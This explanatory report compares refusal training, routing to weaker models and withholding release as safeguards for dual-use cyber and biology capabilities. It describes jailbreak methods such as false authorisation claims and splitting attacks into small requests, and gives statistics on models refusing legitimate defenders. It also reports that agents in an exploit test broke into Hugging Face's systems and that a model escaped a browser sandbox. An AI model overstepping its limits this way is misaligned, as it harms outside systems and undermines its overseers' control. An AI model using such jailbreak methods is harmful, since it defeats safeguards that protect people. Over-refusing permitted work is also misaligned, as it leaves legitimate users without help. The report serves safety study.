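# Refusal, staged release and routing: how three ways of deploying dangerous AI capabilities fail

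## The decision: refuse, withhold or send to a weaker model

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude can write software and advise on laboratory work in biology. The most capable can also find flaws in other people's software and write code that exploits them. These abilities are very useful to people who mean well, but they could also help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A company that has trained such a model has three main ways to try to prevent this misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, send sensitive requests to a weaker model, or withhold the model from general release.

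### One capability, two uses

Dual use makes all three options difficult. A capability is dual use when it has both harmless and harmful uses, so you can't tell from a request which use the person intends. Many cybersecurity capabilities are dual use, because defenders learn whether a system can withstand an attack largely by attacking it. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Looking for flaws is also dual use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, points out that an AI system that discovers vulnerabilities quickly lets an attacker break in or lets a defender patch them first.

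Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from ordinary medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

Many dual-use answers are not worth guarding, though, because an attacker can easily get them elsewhere. Developers need to worry about uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools and models already give. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. A model that finds it today does the same thing but gives no uplift, because scanners already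 detect the flaw.

### Three people, one request

Suppose a flaw in some widely used server software is public and the maker has issued a patch. Three people ask a model, in the same words, for a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to get into a machine. One is a criminal looking for organisations that have not installed the patch yet. Another is a security engineer at a hospital who wants to run the exploit against the hospital's own servers to see whether they are still exposed. The third is a student on a computer security course who wants to see the exploit work.

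That the flaw is already public does not settle the matter. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report, or by studying the patch, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits. The company puts exploit development in a category it calls high-risk dual use, where the legitimate case differs from the harmful one only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Neither fact appears in the sentence that the three people typed. (Asking about historical vulnerabilities counts as benign in the same scheme, so the student would do better to ask how the flaw works than to ask for code.)

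Asking people what they want an exploit for is not a reliable test, because a criminal can claim to work for a hospital as easily as an engineer who does. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point with a more ordinary request, to find the vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone planning to fix the code or to break into it.

Experiments show that the wording of a request can determine whether a model refuses it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests that asked for identical actions, including credential theft, but had different opening lines. All three models refused one request and complied with the other. An attacker can get past such a check by not stating the purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*,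 Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report that o3, one of the company's earlier models, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a slightly blunter version that asked for the same information.

Honest people can be refused more often when they say they are authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned some authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to leave the authorisation out, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because people mention authorisation when a task looks bad. The sample is small (judging by the percentages, only around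 one request in twenty mentioned authorisation), and the models date from 2024. The direction of the effect still matters, because Bengio and colleagues report the opposite result from chemical and biological weapons research, where people got past filters by claiming that they needed the information for legitimate research. A model that cannot check such claims will refuse some legitimate users if it distrusts them all, and help some criminals if it believes them all.

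Newer models have the same problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Models often failed to stay safe across all three versions of a task, and a small rewording of the ambiguous version could change an acceptable answer into an unsafe one. GPT-5.4 generated the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and these two also ranked first and second for usefulness within safe limits, so the ranking is less trustworthy than the general pattern. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness in agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Most agents refused or complied almost entirely according to the user's wording, even when they were working in a hospital or on a power grid. The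 paper calls reliable verification of authorisation impossible. That looks right when a model has only the text of a conversation, but it is too strong as a general claim, since a developer can check who a customer is before the conversation starts.

### Where each option acts

Refusal training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all of its answers. The developer trains the model on examples of good and bad responses, and rewards the good ones, until it declines harmful requests on its own. If the training covered requests for exploits, the model refuses the criminal, the engineer and the student alike. A model trained with the newer method that Yuan and colleagues propose may instead explain the flaw in general terms and leave out the working code. That may be enough for the student, but it doesn't help the engineer, who needs code to run.

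Routing happens outside the model, on the developer's servers. A safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system, reads the requests and answers and flags those in a protected category. The server then passes a flagged request to a less capable fallback model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 works this way, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, with the older GPT-5.2 as the fallback. Under routing, all three people get their answers from the weaker model. If the flaw is easy to exploit and the weaker model does not refuse, each may get a working exploit, but the criminal could have got that from the weaker model anyway. If the flaw is hard to exploit, they get a poor attempt or none.

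Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls a fallback answer a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is surely true for the student, but for the engineer with a hard flaw, a fallback may be little better than a refusal. The engineer still gets the strong model's help with everything the classifier doesn't flag. For another of its models, Opus 5, Anthropic lists exploit generation and penetration testing among the requests that may trigger a fallback, while secure coding stays with the stronger model.

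Withholding takes effect before anyone types a prompt. The developer keeps the model from general release and gives it to a few chosen users or to none. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which went only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. The criminal gets nothing. The engineer gets the complete exploit if the hospital is among the chosen users, and otherwise nothing. The student gets no help, even with essays and statistics homework, because withholding removes the whole model, while refusing or sending to a weaker model removes one kind of answer. Developers cite this heavy loss to people with no interest in exploits when they argue for a filter instead. Anthropic says that holding Fable 5 back until its biology safeguards were better would have delayed general access by weeks or months, though this is the company's own estimate and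 the company earns money from releases.

The options rely on different information. Trained models and classifiers assess text, whereas a developer that withholds a model judges people and organisations without looking at their requests. The options also differ in how well they survive outside the developer's control. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter, it can no longer control who uses the model or route their requests elsewhere. Refusal training remains in the published parameters, but Bengio and colleagues note that simple modifications to a model can defeat its safeguards. On its own servers, a developer can use several of these measures at once, and most large developers do.

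### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. The three people above send the same text, so a rule that looks only at the text has to treat them alike. Allowing the request produces one false negative, the criminal's, and blocking it produces two false positives, so better training cannot bring the number of errors to zero.

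Real requests do differ in wording and detail, so a classifier can usually do better than that. In effect it scores each request for how likely harm is, and the developer chooses the score above which it blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people ask for exploits in a month and 100 of them mean harm. A setting that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones lets 10 harmful users through and turns away 990 legitimate ones. A stricter setting that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 40% of the harmless ones lets 1 harmful user through and turns away 3,960 legitimate ones. The stricter setting therefore turns away 330 more legitimate users for each additional harmful user it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful user could have done with the exploit. If the danger were a biological weapon, a developer might well accept that ratio or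 an even higher one.

A better classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately and can reduce both errors at once. Where the two groups still overlap, someone has to choose which error to accept more of. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Refusal training involves the same tradeoff, but the training examples and rewards determine where the line falls, and nobody sets it directly. With withholding, the tradeoff depends on how many users are given access. A short list shuts out thousands of honest engineers, while a long one will eventually include someone who shouldn't be on it.

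False positives also weaken security, because a hospital that cannot test its servers is easier to break into. In the competition data of Campbell and colleagues, the models refused 12.2% of defenders' requests overall but 43.8% of those about hardening systems (closing off ways to break in). Published false-positive rates can also leave out people like the engineer. Anthropic, writing about biology, counts a false positive when a classifier flags content outside its intended scope. Exploit development is within the scope of the company's cyber classifiers, so by that definition, blocking the hospital's engineer would not count as a false positive.

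When the engineer and the criminal type the same words, a developer can treat them differently only if it knows more than the words. Some developers therefore vet users and give those who pass a more permissive model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is only for vetted professionals, completed 95% of such requests on the company's own benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

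### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, in effect a deliberate false negative. An attacker who is blocked rewords the request or gives a false reason for it, which breaks the assumption in the arithmetic above that harmful requests keep the same wording when the developer tightens the setting. An attacker can also split an attack into many small requests that each look harmless, a method Linder and colleagues discuss as request segmentation. A safeguard that judges one request at a time may then pass all of them.

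Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. A narrow one works for a single behaviour, or needs fresh effort for each new task. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, as if the safeguards were absent. A criminal trying to exploit one unpatched flaw may need only a narrow jailbreak. But a full intrusion has several stages (finding a target, getting in, moving from machine to machine, taking the data), and someone who relies on the model throughout needs a technique that works at every stage. Anthropic calls universal jailbreaks the most concerning. It thinks that probably no model can ever be completely immune to jailbreaks, so it aims to make those that remain so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

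When a developer limits a model to chosen users, other people can't jailbreak it because they have no access to it. To get the same capabilities, they would have to steal an account or the model itself, find a willing accomplice among the chosen users, or wait until another developer releases an equally capable model.

### Three questions for every option

Anyone choosing among the three options, or judging someone else's choice, can ask whom each one stops, how people get round it and what legitimate users lose. A safeguard that makes a bored teenager give up at the first refusal may hardly slow a well-funded criminal group that keeps trying for weeks. A bypass is more serious if it takes little skill and time, and if it works for a whole class of tasks rather than just one. The number of blocked requests only partly measures what legitimate users lose, because a student who gets a slightly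 weaker answer loses much less than an engineer who gets no answer in the middle of an attack.

Before choosing any of the three, a developer has to find out how much uplift the new model would give, meaning how much it would add to what people can already do with other tools. If the criminal is turned away but can download an open-weight model that writes the same exploit, the safeguard stops nobody, and the engineer and the student lose access for no benefit.

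## Measuring what the model would add to an attack

To measure uplift before release, a developer has to estimate what attackers could do with the model and what they can already do without it. Either estimate can easily be wrong.

### Testing with the safeguards off

A model that refuses to write exploits will fail a test of exploit writing, even if an attacker could get it to write them after a jailbreak. Developers therefore test the model with its safeguards off. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two versions with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, has filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with them, describes tests of cyber capability run on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

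For several biology tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, an earlier snapshot without the safeguards against harm. Even this version refused or did poor work on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changes its conclusions, but such failures make a model look safer than it is. Letting the model give up early has the same effect. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 out of 16 milestones in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped short, as a criminal surely would, the average rose to 12.61.

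Public tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's strongest model at the time, scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had recently become public. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

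These tests can themselves do damage. During a run of ExploitGym, another exploit-writing test, agents based on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to isolate its systems better.

The other half of the comparison is the baseline, which is what attackers already have. In biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Under its rules for cyber requests, Anthropic compares a model with other models and tools that are widely available at the time. A fixed baseline counts everything that AI has added since 2021, including help that a criminal can now get from an open-weight model. That is useful for judging how dangerous AI has become, but it doesn't show whether blocking one more model would stop anybody. A moving baseline can show that, but if every company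 measures itself against its competitors, each can say that its model adds little while the total danger keeps growing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) raises this concern about several companies.

### The levels that trigger safeguards

Developers decide in advance which capabilities will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and two tiers for cyber.

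| | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| OpenAI, cyber | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
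| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind |
| Anthropic, cyber | Tier 1: gives meaningful help with known attack techniques, but large operations still need people | Tier 2: runs operations entirely on its own, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to stay in |

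At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model. At Critical, it also requires them during development, and under the 2025 text it had to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent reached High for biology in July 2025. The score of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and the company began to plan as if each new model might reach High in cyber. It first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026.

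In September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated as Critical. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 for cyber but judged that it was moving closer to Tier 2. This rating doesn't necessarily mean the model is much weaker than Astra, because a model can reach Critical by meeting either of two conditions, while Tier 2 requires all three of full autonomy, new offensive methods and persistence. In biology, Anthropic was not sure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, so it assumed that the model had, and it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. In both fields, the company added stronger safeguards than it had given to weaker models at the same level. The levels therefore set minimum safeguards, and decisions about what to add beyond them depend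 largely on judgement.

Deciding whether a model crosses a threshold also depends heavily on judgement, since nobody has defined how much help is "meaningful". Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and all 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, although OpenAI does define severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that cyber thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate.

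### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A level describes how dangerous a model is overall, but a developer that wants to block only part of what the model does has to know which part is dangerous. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI warns against confusing the ability to find a flaw with the ability to write an exploit for it. Two of Anthropic's tests help to separate these abilities.

One test used version 147 of the Firefox browser, whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found. A crash is a sign of a flaw, but it doesn't by itself give an attacker access. The model had to pick a promising crash and build an exploit that could copy a secret file, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. Each model had five attempts at each group, or 250 in all. Since the models were given the crashes, the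 score mostly measures how well they write exploits.

The other test, OSS-Fuzz, used about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model got no clues and had to find a flaw in fully patched software, then exploit it as far as it could. Causing a memory error earned partial credit, and taking control of what the program did next earned full credit.

| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
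| Firefox 147: full exploit | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full control (number of cases) | 17 | 13 | 4 |

The three models found flaws about equally often, but they differed widely in how well they could exploit them. The Firefox results show roughly where Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5. Anthropic gave half marks for control of the processor's registers, small stores of data that help determine what it does next. Opus 5 got at least that far in 87.2% of its attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. Almost all of Mythos 5's advantage came after that point. It completed the exploit in 221 of those 225 attempts (98%), while Opus 5 did so in only 131 of 218 (60%).

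This ability is also new. Anthropic first tried the Firefox task with Opus 4.6, which wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In April 2026, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits.

So most of what Mythos 5.1 would add to an attack is exploit writing, and a developer can focus its safeguards there. Anthropic has partly done this with Fable 5.1, which lets every user look for flaws in source code, as Opus 5 does. Its filters block exploit development and searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches its users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. A filter on source-code searches would greatly hinder defenders, and an attacker could run the same search on Opus 5.

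The evidence that the three models are equally good at finding flaws is weaker than it looks from the table, though. Anthropic chose entry points where some input was already known to cause a crash, so many of the flaws there may be fairly easy to find. A stronger model could still be much better at finding the subtle flaws that only top experts notice, and a test that all three models pass about 80% of the time would barely show the difference.

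### Four classes of cyber request

Anthropic turns this kind of evidence into rules by sorting cyber requests into four classes, according to how much they offer attackers compared with defenders:

- Prohibited use offers attackers far more than defenders. Writing ransomware is an example, and so is disguising malicious code from antivirus software.
- High-risk dual use is everyday work for security professionals but could do great harm in other hands. Exploit development belongs here, as does privilege escalation (turning a limited account on a machine into one with full control).
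- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. Examples are scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign use has little or no potential for abuse, for example fixing a known flaw or analysing logs after a break-in.

The criminal, the hospital's engineer and the student all asked for a working exploit, so all three requests count as high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intends to block on its public models. Their requests are classified differently only when they ask for something else. If the criminal then asks for ransomware, that request is prohibited. The engineer can get help with installing the patch, which is benign, or with scanning the hospital's public servers, which is low-risk, and the student can ask how the flaw works. But the engineer still can't run the one test that would show whether the servers withstand the exploit.

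The same request can also move to a different risk class as other models improve. Looking for a flaw such as Log4Shell is high-risk until another widely available model can find it, and then becomes low-risk. A filter may therefore become pointless within months, so the company has to keep measuring other developers' models as well as its own.

### Predicting a virus's shell

In biology, Anthropic's closest counterpart to the Firefox test concerns adeno-associated viruses, or AAVs. AAVs don't cause disease, and doctors use them to carry gene therapies into cells. Changing the virus's outer shell can make a therapy work better, but many changes stop the shell from assembling. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave each model 1,000 altered shell sequences that Dyno had never published and asked how likely each shell was to assemble.

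The baseline was ESM-2, a publicly available AI system trained on protein sequences. The score measures how often a model gives a working shell a higher probability than a non-working one. Guessing gets 50%. In the hardest version of the test, the models had neither ESM-2 nor any collection of sequences to train on, and they saw no labelled examples before submitting their predictions. Mythos 5.1 still beat ESM-2, and it did better than every other model Anthropic tested under those conditions.

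That counts as uplift, since the model outperformed a specialist tool that anyone can download. But the baseline was a simple use of ESM-2, and a specialist might get more out of it. The test also didn't compare the model with humans. Anthropic describes the task as an early indicator and the simplest version of a much harder problem. A model would have to pass it before it could design new viruses, but passing doesn't show that it can design them.

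The test also gives a developer much less help in deciding what to block than the cyber results do. Someone designing a gene therapy and someone designing a dangerous virus would both use the same prediction to discard shells that won't assemble. There is no later step, like writing the exploit in a cyberattack, that a filter could block while still allowing the earlier work. Anthropic therefore restricts a wide range of dual-use biology research on its strongest public models, which inevitably affects many people doing ordinary science.

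For the CB-2 decision, Anthropic relied more on expert judgment than on test scores. It asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and another gave it 0, so the outcome evidently depends a good deal on who is on the panel. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found plans that were too optimistic and quantities that turned out to be guesses, and these errors were more likely to go uncorrected when the user didn't know enough to object.

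In a separate exercise with less reassuring results, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams those were, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. If generalists can do nearly as well as specialists on a defensive problem, the model may be closer to replacing scarce experts than the ratings suggest. But with only five teams, and none working without the model, the exercise can't show how much of this was due to the model.

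### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published an account by a researcher who helped run such a trial. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

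The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports that 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759).

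Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few people finishing, a trial of this size could easily miss even a doubling of the success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures of smaller steps, though it describes this as a positive trend and not a significant result. These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners at most a modest advantage in the lab.

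The advantage was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without language models on eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with the models outperformed those with only the internet, and sometimes experts, even though the models had safeguards.

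The two trials' results are compatible. A model can supply knowledge and analysis, which is most of what a computer-based problem requires, but it can't supply practised manual skill or notice that a cell culture looks wrong. For someone setting a threshold, the laboratory trial is closer to the real danger, but it is out of date because Mythos 5.1 came out more than a year after the participants finished. Both trials gave the models to beginners, so they are relevant to High and CB-1. They provide little evidence of how much a model would help a trained virologist, which is the concern behind CB-2.

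### From a test to a real attack

Cyber tests leave out much of what an attacker would face. In the Firefox test, Anthropic removed the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code even after an exploit works, and nobody was watching for intruders. The 98% therefore doesn't measure the chance of breaking into somebody's computer. Still, the missing sandbox offers little reassurance, because when OpenAI's testers had Astra attack a hardened browser with its defences in place, the model escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the machine underneath.

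Results on real systems are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set route to the goal. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. A failed attempt in a test is weak evidence of safety, though, because the tester eventually stops, while a criminal group can try thousands of targets and needs to break into only one.

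A test also can't show who will use the model or how well. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, roughly how well attackers organise the AI's work into a whole attack, now separates the more dangerous attackers from the less dangerous ones, and that technical skill no longer does. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, so it probably misses the most careful attackers. Still, it suggests that a developer can't assume a difficult exploit will stay out of an unskilled person's reach.

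The physical obstacles are greater in biology than in cyber. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, keep cultures alive, produce enough of the agent and spread it, and each stage can go wrong in ways that no on-screen test covers. A high score in biology is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a high score in cyber, where the exploit the model writes is already a working part of the attack.

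## Training the model to refuse

A developer that knows which kinds of help are dangerous can train the model to withhold them. This training comes after the model has learned from a vast amount of text and can already do most of what worries the developer. Refusal training mostly changes how the model responds to dangerous requests and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can still bring it out.

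### From a written policy to a trained model

Training a model to refuse starts with a policy that sets out what the model may and may not provide for each kind of sensitive request. OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, was close to a yes-or-no rule. The model had to refuse any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that looked too much like one that did. The newer policy restricts answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, such as detailed instructions and troubleshooting, but usually allows a broad overview. For example, the model may outline common methods of car theft, but it may not coach anyone through them. If the user has announced a plan to hurt someone, the model should decline to give even an overview.

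Next the developer collects requests to train on. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists real user requests, invented ones and blends of the two, which OpenAI built around scenarios involving dangerous agents. The developer also needs to include harmless requests that sound alarming, because without them the model could learn to refuse any request that mentions a virus.

The developer then fine-tunes the model by pairing each request with a desired answer and adjusting the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (usually another AI model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The grader has to reward good help as well as good refusals, because a model rewarded only for refusing would soon refuse everything.

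Finally, the developer tests the model on harmful and harmless requests that were not in its training data. The developer needs both results because a model that always refuses, or never does, gets a perfect score on one of the two sets.

Many developers now include jailbreaks in training. OpenAI has AI models that specialise in attacking other models, such as GPT-Red, and trains its new models to withstand these attacks.

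### Teaching the model the rule

Fine-tuning on examples leaves the model to infer the rule behind them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the rule more directly. OpenAI attaches the relevant part of its safety policy to a request, with an instruction to consult it. A reasoning model works through the policy in writing and then answers. A second model, which also has the policy, checks the results, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones. It then removes the policy from the request and trains a model on the request, the written reasoning and the answer. The trained model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it.

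This should help with requests that nobody foresaw, but only if the model notices that the policy applies. OpenAI trained o3 this way, but o3 still fully answered the technical question when it was worded neutrally, though it refused a blunter version. It apparently didn't recognize that the policy covered the neutral version. In the excerpts of its reasoning that Yuan and colleagues published, o3 treated that version as an ordinary engineering calculation, but identified the blunter one as a request for weapons instructions and cited the policy.

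### Safe completions

OpenAI's answer to this problem was to stop rewarding the model for classifying the person correctly. Its safe completions method, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, rewards the model for what its answer contains. One grader gives the answer a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

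*r* = *h* × *s*

Because the scores are multiplied, a very low score on either one makes the reward low. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer route to the user's goal or clearly explaining a refusal.

Take the request for a working exploit, with made-up scores. The exploit itself might get *h* = 1 but *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 give 0.1. An explanation of the flaw, with advice on checking whether the patch is in place, might get *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the explanation strays into too much detail, *h* might rise to 0.8 while *s* drops to 0.5, and the reward falls to 0.4. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that the policy allows. The model no longer has to work out whether it is talking to the student or the criminal, since it can give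 both the same explanation. (It should still refuse outright if the user states a harmful intention.)

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They compared the two on about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on openly malicious ones, but did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale when the request was malicious.

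That last gain partly results from how the scale works. A flat refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal that adds some safety education gets one mark more, so any model that explains itself will look more helpful. A separate trial with human reviewers is better evidence. They compared answers from the two versions without seeing OpenAI's policy, and found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained version in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. But OpenAI chose these reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, so they may not recognise which laboratory details would help someone make a weapon.

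The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 requests related to biological risk, an AI grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5's reasoning version. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the method alone. Still, a model that has learned to give general answers will probably reveal less when it misjudges a request.

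But partial answers can go wrong too. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the model sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave practical details closely related to it. In one case it wouldn't name a drug dose for injection but gave specific advice on how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of these answers urged the user not to take the drug at all. The injection example is hard to judge because someone trying to keep drug users alive might call it a good answer.

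Other researchers have tried to improve what refusals contain without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### What refusal protects against

Refusal works best against casual misuse, where someone types a harmful request more or less plainly and gives up when the model declines. It can also slow down someone more persistent. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a known biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so a safeguard that sometimes fails still makes the project harder. Occasional failures matter more for cyberattacks, because a criminal may need only one working exploit.

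Refusal also covers requests that no outside filter checks for. OpenAI's real-time misuse monitor for Astra focuses on two areas, cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's standard test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas, including illegal drugs and targeted violence, in seven languages. A developer could build a separate filter for each area, but a model that has learned the policy can already apply some judgement to all of them.

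Training a model to refuse adds almost nothing to the computing power needed to run it. The model has to read the request anyway, and a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces. A separate system that reads everything needs additional computing power for every conversation. OpenAI reports that one such system, which monitors Astra for actions the user didn't authorise, uses a significant amount. Developers spend most of the resources for refusal before release. One portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra and its other safeguards used about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting those used to run the attacking models.

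### How well current models do

Anthropic's September 2026 results come from models running without the production filters. The company tested each model through its programming interface (API) with no added instructions, and again on claude.ai, its consumer service, where a system prompt (standing instructions from Anthropic) comes before every conversation.

| | Harmful requests handled safely: API | Harmful requests handled safely: claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai |
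|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

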